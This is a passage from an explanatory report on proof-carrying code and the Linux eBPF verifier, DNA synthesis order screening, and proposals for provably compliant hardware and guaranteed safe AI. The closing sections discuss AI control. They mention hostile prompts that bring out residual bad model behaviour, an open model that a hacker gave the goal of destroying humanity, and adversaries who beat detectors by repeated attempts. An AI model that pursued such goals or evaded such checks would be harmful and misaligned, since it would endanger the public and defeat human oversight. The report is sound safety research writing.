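Now suppose each move is 20 mm. The tool reaches 200 mm after nine moves and 220 mm after the tenth. The correct formula, 20 + 20k, passes the first two checks and fails the third. If the sender keeps the old formula, it fails the second check, because a 20 mm move does not lead from one of its values to the next. No other formula can succeed, because any formula that stays true after every move must allow 220 mm. The program therefore has no valid proof, and the machine refuses it.

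Finding an invariant takes some thought even for a safe program. "The tool never goes past 200 mm" is true of the 15 mm version, but it fails the second check because a tool at 190 mm would satisfy it, and one more move would take the tool to 205 mm. The tool never stops at 190 mm, but the statement doesn't rule that out, so the sender has to supply a more exact one.

None of this arithmetic refers to what the machine is making, so the proof would be the same for a bracket and for part of a gun.

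### Why the rule can be public

A sender must know the safety rule to prove that a program follows it, so the method requires publishing the rule. Publishing a banknote detector's criteria, by contrast, would show forgers what to avoid.

The tool's rule offers no such help. A sender who knows about the 200 mm limit can see why the 20 mm program will fail, but can get it accepted only by changing it so that the tool stays within 200 mm. The machine's owner is happy to run the changed program.

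In a sound system of logic, every permitted step leads from true statements to true statements, so no sequence of steps can end in a false one, however ingenious the person who wrote it. Repeated attempts don't help either, because there is no valid proof that, for example, 220 is less than 200. The system easily satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle because it relies on no secrets.

If a published rule leaves out a hazard, hostile readers can notice the omission as well as helpful ones. But the receiver can correct the rule and ask senders for new proofs, which is much easier than changing a mark already printed on billions of banknotes.

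### Proofs and signatures

Many devices instead accept software based on a signature. Necula and Lee considered this alternative, in which a trusted compiler signs each program it produces. They expected signatures to be quicker to check than proofs and much quicker to create. They objected that a signature shows only where a program came from, and a signer can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one.

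If a workshop manager signed the 20 mm program without doing the sum, the tool would run past the end of the axis. Signatures also depend on secret keys, which somebody has to issue, guard and cancel if they are stolen. Proofs don't need these keys, because a valid proof is equally reliable whoever supplies it.

Still, a proof can't establish whether the person who sent a program had permission to use the machine, or who is responsible for the result. The two kinds of certificate establish different things, so a device could sensibly require both. Linux developers have taken an interest in both for kernel programs. The December 2025 Linux Plumbers Conference scheduled a discussion of signing alongside talks on how the kernel checks what programs do.

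### What a valid proof leaves open

Even a perfect proof applies only to the machine that the policy describes. Omohundro, who later co-wrote the proposal for provably compliant hardware, argued in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013) that software on a reliable computer can follow its model almost exactly. But he argued that a proof can constrain a physical system only with some probability, since a cosmic ray might flip a bit of memory. In the tool example, a slipping belt could leave the tool somewhere other than 20 + 15k. The rule might also be accurate but incomplete. If someone leaves a clamp on the axis at 100 mm, a tool that never goes past 170 mm will still hit it.

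Another weakness is that some safe programs never get a proof. Logicians have shown that no general procedure can find one for every safe program, and Necula and Lee called the difficulty of automating the search one of the most serious obstacles to practical use. Proofs can also grow exponentially with the length of the program in the worst case, although none of Necula and Lee's did.

A sender who can't prove a program safe can often make the proof easier by adding safety checks to the program. For example, if the number of moves depends on a sensor reading, the sender may be unable to prove any fixed maximum. But the program can test before each move whether the tool would pass 200 mm, and stop if it would. This check slows the program slightly but makes it easy to prove safe.

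The guarantee also fails if the proof checker contains a mistake. A five-page checker is short enough to read carefully, but one for everyday use must handle many more kinds of reasoning. The best evidence on how well such checkers work comes from Linux.

### The verifier in Linux

Linux's eBPF programs descend from the Berkeley packet filters in the 1996 experiment, and the kernel loads one only after its verifier has cleared it. Unlike Necula and Lee's checker, the verifier isn't given a safety proof, so it has to establish that the program is safe by analyzing the code.

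Many of its rules are public. According to *eBPF verifier*, a program may not read a storage slot that it has never filled. It may read the 13th and 14th bytes of a packet only after confirming that the packet has at least 14 bytes. To apply such rules, the verifier tracks the smallest and largest numbers that each slot could hold. When a program tests whether a number is greater than 8, the verifier records a minimum of 9 on one path and a maximum of 8 on the other. To save time, it skips a path if it has already cleared the same point for a wider range of possibilities.

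Each of Meta's servers runs more than 50 eBPF programs, and the verifier that checks them has about 20,000 lines of code, according to *eBPF Misbehavior Detection* (Lyu, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested the verifier by writing their own specification of a safe program, generating large numbers of programs and looking for cases where the verifier's result did not match the specification. They found more than a dozen new faults. Some could have let an attacker take over the computer or read protected data, while others made the verifier reject harmless programs and wasted hours of developers' time.

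Other researchers have applied mathematical proof to the verifier itself. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) describe four years of checking how the verifier tracks numbers with automated proof methods. Some of the verifier's operations gave wrong answers on their own, and only a later step corrected them. Rutgers University's *Verifying the eBPF Verifier in the Linux Kernel with Agni* reports that the project's tool, Agni, is now part of the kernel's routine automated testing. However, Agni covers only one component, and the code around that component keeps changing. Sun and Su's *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* notes that frequent updates continue to introduce errors, and proposes a way to run extensions safely even when the verifier makes a mistake.

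Lyu and colleagues trace part of the trouble to the lack of a complete and exact written statement of what makes an eBPF program safe. Linux publishes its code and a good deal of documentation, but developers had to piece the rules together from mailing lists, code comments and test cases, and they did not always agree. In one case the verifier accepted an operation but rejected a close equivalent that carried the same risk. The rules were public in that anyone could read the code that applied them, but they fell well short of the kind of policy that Necula and Lee had in mind.

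### Letting eBPF programs bring proofs

If the verifier's complexity causes its faults, one remedy is to move most of the reasoning out of the kernel. A 2021 proposal to the Linux Plumbers Conference was to freeze the kernel's part of the verifier and have applications supply formal proofs. This approach is close to the 1996 design, and it ran into one of the problems Necula and Lee had foreseen. According to *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026), the proofs in one such project, ExoBPF, turned out to be very large, and its developers abandoned the project.

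Hao Sun's proposal of November 2025 is more modest, because it keeps the existing verifier and requires a proof only where the verifier gets stuck. Sun and Zhendong Su had presented the design earlier that year in a prize-winning paper, *Prove It to the Kernel*.

Cai and colleagues give an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program has an 800-byte block of memory and fills it in two stages. The first stage writes some number of bytes, u, and the second starts at position u and writes at most 800 − u. The second stage can't go past u + (800 − u) = 800, so the program is safe. But the verifier tracks the second stage's starting position and length separately, each as a number from 0 to 800. It adds the two maximums, gets 1,600 and rejects the program.

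In Sun's design, the verifier pauses there until it receives a proof that the u's cancel. This proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. The proofs in Sun's tests ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes.

Sun's public collection held about 1,500 files, but the reported tests covered only 512 programs. Alexei Starovoitov, a maintainer of the eBPF code, asked why. Sun replied that many of the files came from the same source programs, compiled with different settings, and that 512 remained after duplicates were removed. That makes the 403 successes among them more convincing, because counting duplicates would have inflated the figure. The figure applies only to programs that the verifier had refused, and it does not show how often developers run into such refusals.

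Sun's 5,000-line checker is a quarter of the verifier's length but far longer than five pages. Cai and colleagues tried to prove it correct and found 13 faults. The checker accepted the conclusions of some steps without examining them, including about 7% of the steps in the proofs from Sun's own evaluation. Some of its rules of reasoning were correct for ordinary whole numbers but not for the fixed-size numbers that computers use. Other faults were in how the checker handled memory. The team showed that a kernel with this checker would accept forged proofs of false statements. The logic itself was sound, but the checker did not enforce it, so the reason for making the rule public no longer held.

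For their replacement, Keel, they wrote an exact description of a correct checker in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and proved that such a checker accepts a proof only when the safety condition holds. They then proved that the kernel's C code matches the description, releases all the memory it takes and finishes in time proportional to the size of its input. The proofs about the C code took about 65,000 lines of Lean.

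In tests on Sun's 1,588 files, Keel and the original checker led to the same decisions, loading 1,226 and refusing 362. Keel also rejected the forgeries and was 1.3 times as fast as the original overall. This is good evidence that careful verification doesn't have to make a checker slower or stricter. The team ran the tests on an early version of Linux 6.19 with Sun's patches, and these conditions differ from everyday use on other people's machines.

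Keel's guarantee still depends on parts that nobody has proved correct, including the section of the verifier that writes out the safety condition, the mathematical description of how C and the kernel behave, and the compiler that turns C code into machine instructions. Omohundro had warned about compilers, citing Ken Thompson's demonstration that a doctored compiler can insert a back door that appears in no source code.

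Cai and colleagues developed the proofs with two AI tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Lean checked every proof, so they did not have to rely on either tool being right. Similarly, Necula and Lee's theorem prover could be a toy or make mistakes, and the kernel would still be safe as long as the checker was sound.

Several other groups have divided the work similarly. *VEP*, by Wu, Feng and colleagues, describes a system in which programmers annotate their code, a tool outside the kernel verifies it, and a small checker confirms the result. Hamza and Zavalia, in *A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs* (2025), generate the certificates automatically, and only their checker has to run in a protected place. The kernel's developers have also made rejections easier to understand. According to the *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/diagnostics.c*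 (2026), Linux 7.3 reports which events in a program led to its rejection, so that the programmer can fix it.

Fink (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, returns more fully to the original idea. The sender's certificate includes an invariant for each loop, and the kernel checks that the invariant holds at the start, still holds after each iteration and is strong enough to prove every memory access safe. The tool on the 200 mm axis had to pass the same checks. The early prototype handles only some eBPF programs, and Fink treats the safety policy as an unsolved part of the design. The policy for the 1996 packet filters was only a few lines long. One for eBPF would have to cover every instruction and every kernel function that a program may call, and someone would have to update it as Linux changes.

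## Screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences, to 2024

Companies that make DNA to order rely on a detector, which compares each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If they find a close match, they check who the customer is and why that person wants the DNA. They use a detector because nobody can yet write a rule for dangerous DNA that is as exact as an engineer's rule for which parts of memory a program may use. Such a rule isn't yet possible because biologists often can't predict from a sequence what it will do in a living organism.

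DNA is a chain of four chemical units called bases, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. A customer orders a piece of DNA by sending its sequence as text, and the supplier builds the molecule and ships it. Laboratories use made-to-order DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and industrial processes. It has also become cheap. According to Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, it cost more than $10 per base pair in 2002, when researchers first assembled an infectious virus from synthetic DNA, and the price has since fallen more than a thousandfold. (A base pair is a base and its partner on the opposite strand.)

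The order is a natural place for a check. The supplier has the whole sequence, a name and a shipping address before making any DNA. The detector runs on the supplier's computers, so a customer can't remove it, as the owner of a 3D printer might remove one from the printer. There are also few companies to persuade, since members of one industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), screen an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis.

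Some suppliers were screening orders by the early 2000s, but many were not. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describe how a *Guardian* reporter showed this in June 2006. Using an invented company name, the reporter ordered 78 of the smallpox virus's 185,000 base pairs and had them delivered to a house in London. The fragment was harmless, but the story led to calls for stricter regulation.

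### How a supplier screens an order

The US government recommends a method called Best Match. Software moves along the order one stretch, or window, at a time and finds the most similar sequence in a large reference collection such as GenBank, a public database that the US National Institutes of Health maintains. Under HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), a window is a sequence of concern if its closest match comes from a regulated pathogen or toxin, unless an unregulated organism has the same sequence. (HHS is the US Department of Health and Human Services.)

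The software also has to compare proteins. Cells read DNA three bases at a time, and different triplets can specify the same building block of a protein, so two genes with different sequences can produce the same protein. The software therefore translates the order from three starting points on each of the two strands and compares all six translations with known proteins.

Only the closest match counts, which reduces false positives. Related organisms share many genes, so a supplier that flagged every resemblance to a pathogen would stop much ordinary biological research.

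Under the IGSC's protocol, an expert then reviews each match and decides whether to accept the order, accept it after further checks on the customer, or reject it. The first US guidance, HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, stressed that a sequence of concern does not by itself make an order suspicious. A laboratory developing a vaccine, for example, may need genes from the pathogen the vaccine targets.

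The supplier verifies every customer's identity and checks each customer against government lists of restricted parties. If the order contains a sequence of concern, the supplier also looks for evidence of a legitimate purpose, such as a research plan, a grant, past publications or approval from the customer's institution. HHS tells suppliers to refuse the order and contact the FBI if they can't resolve their doubts.

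### The customer check as clearance

A supplier that follows these rules makes nothing until screening is finished, so its default is "refuse unless cleared", as with the 3D printers under New York's law. For most orders, it requires only evidence that the sequence doesn't resemble a known hazard. If the detector finds a match, someone who can vouch for the customer must give the supplier a positive reason to proceed.

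The detector can't tell apart two customers who order the same gene, one to make a vaccine and the other to cause harm. But the supplier can ask the biosafety officer, who oversees dangerous materials at a research institution and may know what the laboratory does and whether the institution has approved the project. A photocopier that detects a banknote has no similar way to check whether the copy is for a legitimate use, such as a picture in a magazine.

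Suppliers ask for evidence of a legitimate purpose only after a match, so when the detector misses a dangerous sequence, they also skip the stricter customer check.

During consultation on the 2010 guidance, some people proposed a national list of approved customers, which would have let suppliers clear familiar laboratories quickly. The U.S. Government rejected the idea because new legitimate customers appear all the time and companies would have had to share their customer lists.

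### The rules from 2009 to 2024

Suppliers wrote the first common rules themselves, partly hoping to influence any law that followed. In 2009 they disagreed about how much human review to require. A group of German firms wanted experts to examine the closest matches. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed an automatic comparison with a fixed list, which would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics said the proposal was weaker than what many firms already did, and its sponsors withdrew it within months.

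In November 2009 GeneArt, DNA2.0 and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, committed members to screening the complete sequence of every synthetic gene order. The protocol also covered checking customers, keeping records, refusing and reporting orders, and complying with the law. A 2017 update allowed members to sell genes from regulated pathogens only to laboratories doing legitimate research. Members also agreed not to make any sequence whose best match was the smallpox virus.

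The HHS guidance of October 2010 was the first DNA screening guidance from a national government, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. It was voluntary and covered only double-stranded DNA. HHS had first proposed screening only orders of at least 200 base pairs. After critics called that limit arbitrary, HHS recommended screening every such order, whatever its length, but kept 200 base pairs as the shortest sequence of concern that suppliers should be able to find within an order.

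HHS revised the guidance in October 2023 to cover RNA, which some viruses use for their genes, and single-stranded DNA. The revision also extended responsibility beyond suppliers to resellers, research institutions, users and the makers of synthesis machines. HHS wanted suppliers to shorten the screening window to 50 bases within three years. It also wanted them to flag, as soon as practical, sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if no regulated organism contained them.

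The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It required recipients of federal research funds to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that followed the screening rules. Since federally funded scientists are a large share of the market, this gave suppliers a strong reason to comply. But suppliers would attest to their own compliance, and Epstein and colleagues note that the government had no formal method of verifying it.

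In September 2024 OSTP exempted sequences that come from regulated organisms but pose no known risk, and gave researchers until April 2025 to comply with its screening framework. A presidential order of May 2025 then directed agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the HHS preparedness office.

The International Organization for Standardization published a standard for synthetic DNA in March 2024 (ISO 2024). It sets the minimum length of a sequence of concern at 50 base pairs and recommends that suppliers know who their customers are. Peresson (2025) notes in *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape* that the standard gives few details about how to screen.

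| Rule | What it covers | Shortest sequence to detect | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2010 | Double-stranded DNA | 200 base pairs | Voluntary |
| US guidance, 2023 | DNA and RNA, single- or double-stranded | 200 bases, falling to 50 within three years | Voluntary |
| US framework, 2024 | DNA and RNA, single- or double-stranded | 200 bases, falling to 50 in 2026 | Condition of federal research funding |
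| International standard, 2024 | Double-stranded DNA | 50 base pairs | Voluntary |

*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* reported in 2024 that no country required suppliers to screen orders before filling them. However, *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* explains that suppliers in more than 50 countries need screening to comply with legally binding export controls. In most places, though, a supplier faces a penalty only if regulators find that it has shipped dangerous sequences abroad without a license.

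### Why short sequences are harder to screen

Shorter windows let suppliers catch smaller pieces of a hazard, but they give the software less information. With four possible bases at each position, there are about a million possible sequences of 10 bases. Any particular one would appear about a thousand times by chance in a billion random bases, so a match would be almost no evidence of a hazard. There are about a billion billion possible sequences of 30 bases, and the chance of finding a particular one in a billion random bases is about one in a billion.

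Coincidental matches are therefore a small problem at 50 bases, at least when the match must be exact. Shared ancestry is a larger problem, because harmless organisms often have stretches of DNA identical to those of their dangerous relatives. A longer window is more likely to include a difference that separates them.

### Harder than banknotes

A DNA supplier has to recognize dangerous sequences directly, because pathogens carry no added mark like the one central banks could print on money for a detector to find. Baum and colleagues compare DNA screening with banknote detection and identify three further difficulties. Scientists keep discovering new viruses, so the list of hazards needs frequent updates. Someone who extracted the list from a machine might learn about biological threats, while a banknote detector's criteria are useful only to forgers. Orders may also be trade secrets that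 customers don't want outsiders to read.

Resemblance is also weaker evidence of harm in DNA than in money, because a gene from a dangerous bacterium may only help the cell digest sugar. Congress ran into this problem in 2004, when it banned unauthorized synthesis of the smallpox virus and of any virus that contains more than 85% of the smallpox virus's gene sequence. The ban arguably covers vaccinia, the virus in the smallpox vaccine, and DNA manufacturers worried that an ordinary order might implicate them in a serious crime.

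A rule based on what a sequence does would be better, but a 2010 National Academies study concluded that scientists could not yet predict from a sequence whether it would cause disease. For the same reason, HHS said that year that it could not compile a full list of hazards beyond the regulated organisms. Screening continued to use resemblance as a stand-in for function, and a 2025 test with AI-redesigned proteins showed how much the two can differ.

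The uncertainty about function has made it hard to measure how well detectors work. For *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent test sequences to the developers of screening tools without revealing which were hazards. Every tool caught more than 95% of the sequences of concern and classified more than 97% of all sequences correctly. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, however, reports that four screening systems agreed on just over 80% of 1.1 million sequences.

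The larger collection deliberately included unregulated relatives of listed pathogens, and people disagree about whether these count as hazards. NIST built its test from existing recommendations, but some of the disagreements there also came from different definitions. A tool can therefore score well against one definition and still treat many borderline orders differently from other tools.

### Public lists and private databases

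Governments publish lists of regulated organisms, and most of these organisms' genomes are public. Suppliers who use the lists don't have to decide for themselves which organisms are dangerous, and customers can find out in advance whether they will need to explain an order. But the lists cover whole organisms, including their harmless genes, and leave out new threats until officials add them.

The IGSC built a shared database from the regulated lists, and its members combine it with their own software. Diggans and Leproust (2019), in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*, explain that new members must pass a test using a set of sequences. But each company keeps the details of its system private, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the system is good enough. In 2024 outside researchers tested suppliers' screening and reported gaps, but the IGSC called their test misleading.

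Diggans and Leproust, who worked at the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, wanted a public database that listed genes involved in causing harm and explained how they do so. They pointed to software security, where public catalogs of known flaws help engineers build better defenses. They argued that a list of genes is not a recipe, and that the benefits of cheap, accurate screening that scientists could inspect would outweigh the added risk.

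HHS, however, warns in its 2023 guidance that a collection of all the sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity would itself be a security risk, and calls for encryption and controls on who may use it. Baum and colleagues add that publicly listing a newly recognized threat would draw attention to it and make it more credible.

Both arguments have force, but they apply best to different entries. Hiding the name of a pathogen that governments already regulate achieves little. But a hostile reader may first learn where to look from the entry for a newly discovered hazard. Unlike software engineers, biologists can't fix the flaw with an update; they may need years to develop a vaccine.

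### Comparing two secrets

SecureDNA is a free screening system that grew out of a project at MIT. It scrambles each order and a hazard list in the same way, so a supplier can compare them without revealing the order to anyone or seeing the list.

A scrambling function turns a piece of DNA into a number that reveals nothing obvious about the piece. The same piece always produces the same number, so two people can compare numbers to see whether their pieces match. But DNA has only four bases, so with an ordinary scrambling function, someone could scramble huge numbers of possible pieces and look for the same results. To prevent this, SecureDNA uses a function that depends on a secret key, and keeps the key away from both the supplier and the database.

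A check then works like this:

1. The supplier's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, the shortest of them 30 bases long, and disguises each one with a random number.
2. Separate computers called keyservers apply the secret key to the disguised pieces and return them.
3. The supplier's software removes the disguise, which leaves each piece scrambled with the key.
4. The supplier sends the scrambled pieces to the database, which contains hazards scrambled with the same key.
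5. The database looks for identical entries and returns a result: accept, alert or deny.

Simple arithmetic shows how the supplier can remove the disguise after the keyserver has applied the secret key. Suppose a piece of DNA corresponds to the number 7 and the key is 3. The supplier multiplies 7 by a random number, 5, and sends 35 to the keyserver, which multiplies it by 3 and returns 105. The supplier divides by 5 and gets 21, which is 7 times the key, although the keyserver has received only 35. In this example, the supplier could divide 21 by 7 to find the key. The real system uses mathematical operations that nobody can feasibly reverse in that way.

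The key is the most sensitive part, so SecureDNA's designers split it into shares held by several keyservers. In their example, any three of five shares are enough to do the scrambling. The keyservers never assemble the whole key, and they regularly replace their shares so that old stolen ones become useless. They also limit how many pieces anyone can scramble, which prevents a user from working through every possibility.

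This design comes closer to Kerckhoffs's principle than the banknote detector does, because its designers have published the method and most of the code and can change the key without changing anything in nature. The database operator can still determine an order's length and which scrambled entries it matched, so privacy is only partial. The version that Baum and colleagues tested could protect a secret list of hazards, but every hazard on its list was already public. An outside review, *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025), found weaknesses in how the system's computers confirm each other's identity.

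SecureDNA also produces two kinds of signed certificate. One gives the supplier a dated record of how many pieces the system checked and which version of the database it used, which the supplier can show later if someone misuses the DNA. The other is an exemption, signed by a biosafety officer, that lets a particular laboratory order particular hazards, such as avian influenza for a team developing a poultry vaccine. The researcher placing the order confirms their identity with a physical security key or a one-time code, and the system notifies the head of the laboratory and the biosafety officer.

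An order with an exemption is fully a certified command, because a computer can check the signature without a reviewer having to call anyone. Its weakness, as with signatures generally, is that the protection depends on how carefully the signer, here the biosafety officer, checks the work. But that officer is much better placed to judge the work than someone at a DNA company who doesn't know the customer.

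### False alarms and the cost of review

The best published figures on false alarms come from SecureDNA's own developers, who screened more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers. The system would have denied about 0.4% of them. The developers found that every one of these was closely related to the hazard it had matched, so by their definition none was a random false alarm.

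A customer might count any denial of a legitimate order as a false alarm, even if the detector identified the sequence correctly. The suppliers had already chosen to make this DNA, presumably for legitimate researchers, so nearly all the denials would have stopped lawful work until someone cleared it. At this rate, the developers expected fewer than 100 initial denials a day worldwide, few enough for people to review.

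Older screening methods need more human review. According to Diggans and Leproust, screening software had a high rate of false positives, and interpreting the matches generally required someone with a PhD in bioinformatics. That labor costs roughly the same as DNA gets cheaper, so it makes up a larger share of the price, which gives suppliers with thin profit margins a reason not to screen. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of £0.95 per order for checking the legitimacy of customers who order gene-length DNA, and identifies cost as a major barrier to wider screening.

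Computing costs much less than human review. SecureDNA's prototype servers cost about $8,000 a year and could screen 10 billion base pairs in that time, which works out to less than a tenth of a cent for a gene of 1,000 base pairs. Suppliers also need their own computers, but one $2,000 desktop would be enough for most of them. A system therefore saves the most money by sending fewer orders to human reviewers.

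### When the supplier is a machine on the bench

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the customer's laboratory. Researchers like these machines partly because they don't have to send confidential sequences to another company. But this also means that no one at a supplier reviews the order or sees a shipping address, and the screening happens inside a device that the customer controls.

HHS's 2023 guidance aims to give DNA synthesizers safeguards like those that DNA suppliers use. It says makers should sell synthesizers only to customers whose legitimacy they have verified, and should build in software that authenticates users and screens every sequence before synthesis. The screening should be as good as a supplier's and use a current database. HHS also encourages makers to keep a log of what each machine produces, and wants the machine to report attempts to tamper with it.

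An up-to-date database is difficult to put in a device, because HHS doesn't want makers to store sensitive hazard lists where users could extract them. One solution is to check each order over the internet, and HHS suggests that makers consider cryptographic methods that keep the order private. Baum and colleagues found that a $50 computer could run the customer's side of SecureDNA fast enough for a benchtop machine. But if screening is required, a laboratory can't make even harmless DNA when its network fails.

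Errors are also more serious without a reviewer. A DNA company can treat SecureDNA's result as advice and investigate a denial, but on a benchtop machine the result is final unless the user has an exemption. A false positive that a supplier's expert might have cleared in minutes could delay an experiment while a biosafety officer considers an exemption request.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that software can't enforce screening on a machine whose hardware permits synthesis without it. HHS therefore relies heavily on controlling who has the machines, including those sold before the guidance and those that pass to new owners. If a synthesizer runs only on chemicals that its maker sells, HHS recommends that the maker verify the customer when selling the chemicals, even if nobody did so when selling the machine.

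## The proposal that machines run only proved commands, 2023 and 2024

A benchtop DNA synthesizer has to enforce its rules while its owner controls it, with no supplier reviewing the order. In September 2023 Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, a researcher at Beneficial AI Research, proposed a general solution for dangerous machines. Protected hardware inside each machine would let it act only after checking a proof or a signature. The idea works well for rules about the machine's own behavior. It is harder to apply to a rule that the machine must make nothing dangerous, because someone has to define "dangerous", and the definitions people can write down are mostly lists.

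### From proved programs to provable contracts

Tegmark and Omohundro were mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly any mental task. They reasoned that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world, so they wanted checks at the points where those actions happen.

The proposal's broadest term is a "provably compliant system", which is any combination of hardware, software and social rules that provably meets a formal specification. Proof-carrying code is the software version. "Provably compliant hardware" is a physical device that operates under a "provable contract", a rule that secure hardware enforces by checking for compliance before the device acts. The term "provable contract" comes from smart contracts, which are programs that carry out a blockchain transaction only when certain conditions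 hold. A provable contract is meant to make a breach physically impossible, rather than deter it with a penalty as an ordinary contract does.

A provable contract can require a proof, a signature or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Because people will need to revise these contracts, the paper adds meta-contracts, which set the rules for creating or changing other contracts. A meta-contract might specify a voting procedure.

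In the paper's main example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, the design software, the data center's chips, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each work only with a proof of safety, so any one working check would stop the attack.

People would write the specifications, with AI's help. AI could write the programs and the proofs, but not the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro also expected that the finished programs would generally not be neural networks, which they considered too messy inside to verify. They called this expectation controversial. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and other tools would turn those methods into ordinary code. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy example in which an automated tool analyzed a network that had learned to add and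 wrote a Python program that did the same thing. The researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including those not in the training data.

### One command, from request to motor

As an illustration, suppose the workshop printer that makes the bracket has a provable contract with two terms. The print head must stay between 0 and 200 mm on each axis, and a trained operator must approve each job. A job would then go through these steps:

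1. The operator asks an AI system for a bracket that fits a particular pipe.
2. The AI designs the bracket, writes the motion program and finds a proof that the print head stays within the limits.
3. The operator looks over the design and signs the program.
4. A secure chip in the printer works out, from the program it received, exactly what needs proving. It then checks the proof and the signature.
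5. If both are valid, the chip uses a secret key to authorize the program, and the motor controllers run it. They ignore any program that lacks this authorization.

The AI could be careless or even hostile without endangering the 200 mm limit. The approval requirement is only as reliable as the operator.

Tamper sensing is useful only because the motors can't run without the secret key in the last step. If someone breaks into the chip, it erases the key and the motors stop accepting programs, so the break-in disables the printer instead of removing its restrictions.

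Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. The contract would specify which readings make the device warn other devices on its network and which make it erase its data. Some equipment might also contain fuses that disable it, or a mechanism that destroys dangerous chemicals or biological material during a break-in.

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that these defenses create a new weakness, because someone who can't take over a machine may still be able to disable it by setting off its sensors. They propose comparing several sensors, since an attacker might also deceive one. Apple and Intel already sell chips with protected areas for secret keys, but Tegmark and Omohundro want a proof that a device would detect every physically possible attack. They list this as a research problem, along with developing a basic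 mathematical framework for provably compliant hardware.

### Why detection and good intentions seemed too weak

Testing works reasonably well against accidents, because a machine that rarely fails in realistic tests will probably rarely fail in ordinary use. But an adversary searches for the rare failures. Suppose a detector stops 99% of forbidden designs. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an adversary would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. Real attempts are not independent, and a good detector may block them all for the same reason. But an adversary who learns from each refusal can also do better than chance, and AI makes it easy to make many attempts. A sound proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, however many an adversary submits.

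Tegmark and Omohundro considered good intentions in the AI itself equally unreliable. AI companies train their models on human feedback so that the models behave as people prefer. The paper cites research finding that if this training makes bad behavior rarer without eliminating it, hostile prompts can still bring it out. People can also alter a model or replace it. Tegmark and Omohundro note that one of Meta's language models leaked within a week after the company gave researchers access, and that a hacker gave another open model the goal of destroying humanity. One company's well-behaved AI does not restrain such models, but a rule inside a DNA synthesizer applies to commands from any AI.

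The paper argues that proof is the only route to guaranteed safety. It relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since computers have a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro infer that any safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a sufficiently capable AI may find a way to do so.

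The inference is right for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely. If the axioms omit a fact, a proof may be impossible for that reason alone. For example, if they leave out the metal stop at the end of a printer's axis, nobody can prove that the print head will stop there, even though it will.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In May 2024 Tegmark and Omohundro joined 15 other researchers in proposing a broader framework called "guaranteed safe AI". Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, divide a safety guarantee into three parts and rank the ways of building each one:

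| Part | Purpose | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model with a proof that it agrees with the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | The general impressions of human judges | A formal definition, written by hand, of a broad safety property |
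| Verifier | Shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right | Improvised tests | A proof, or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure |

The world model is the main addition to the 1996 design, which needed only a description of a processor and its memory. A physical machine is less predictable, so the framework allows a model that covers a range of possible behaviors, and the verifier must check all of them.

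For example, suppose the tool on the 200 mm axis starts at 20 mm and makes ten moves of 15 mm, but the belt may slip, making each move up to 2 mm too short or too long. After ten moves the tool is somewhere between 20 + 10 × 13 = 150 mm and 20 + 10 × 17 = 190 mm, so the program still has a valid proof. If each move could be off by 4 mm, the tool could reach 20 + 10 × 19 = 210 mm. The machine would have to refuse the program, even though ten errors of that size in the same direction might never happen.

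The framework also allows probabilistic guarantees. If a world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a program proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. If ε is one in a million, a job of 1,000 steps has at least a 99.9% chance of staying safe. If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee for the same job falls to 37%, even though the proof is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the system for signs that its world model is wrong, and having a simple backup that can bring it to a safe state.

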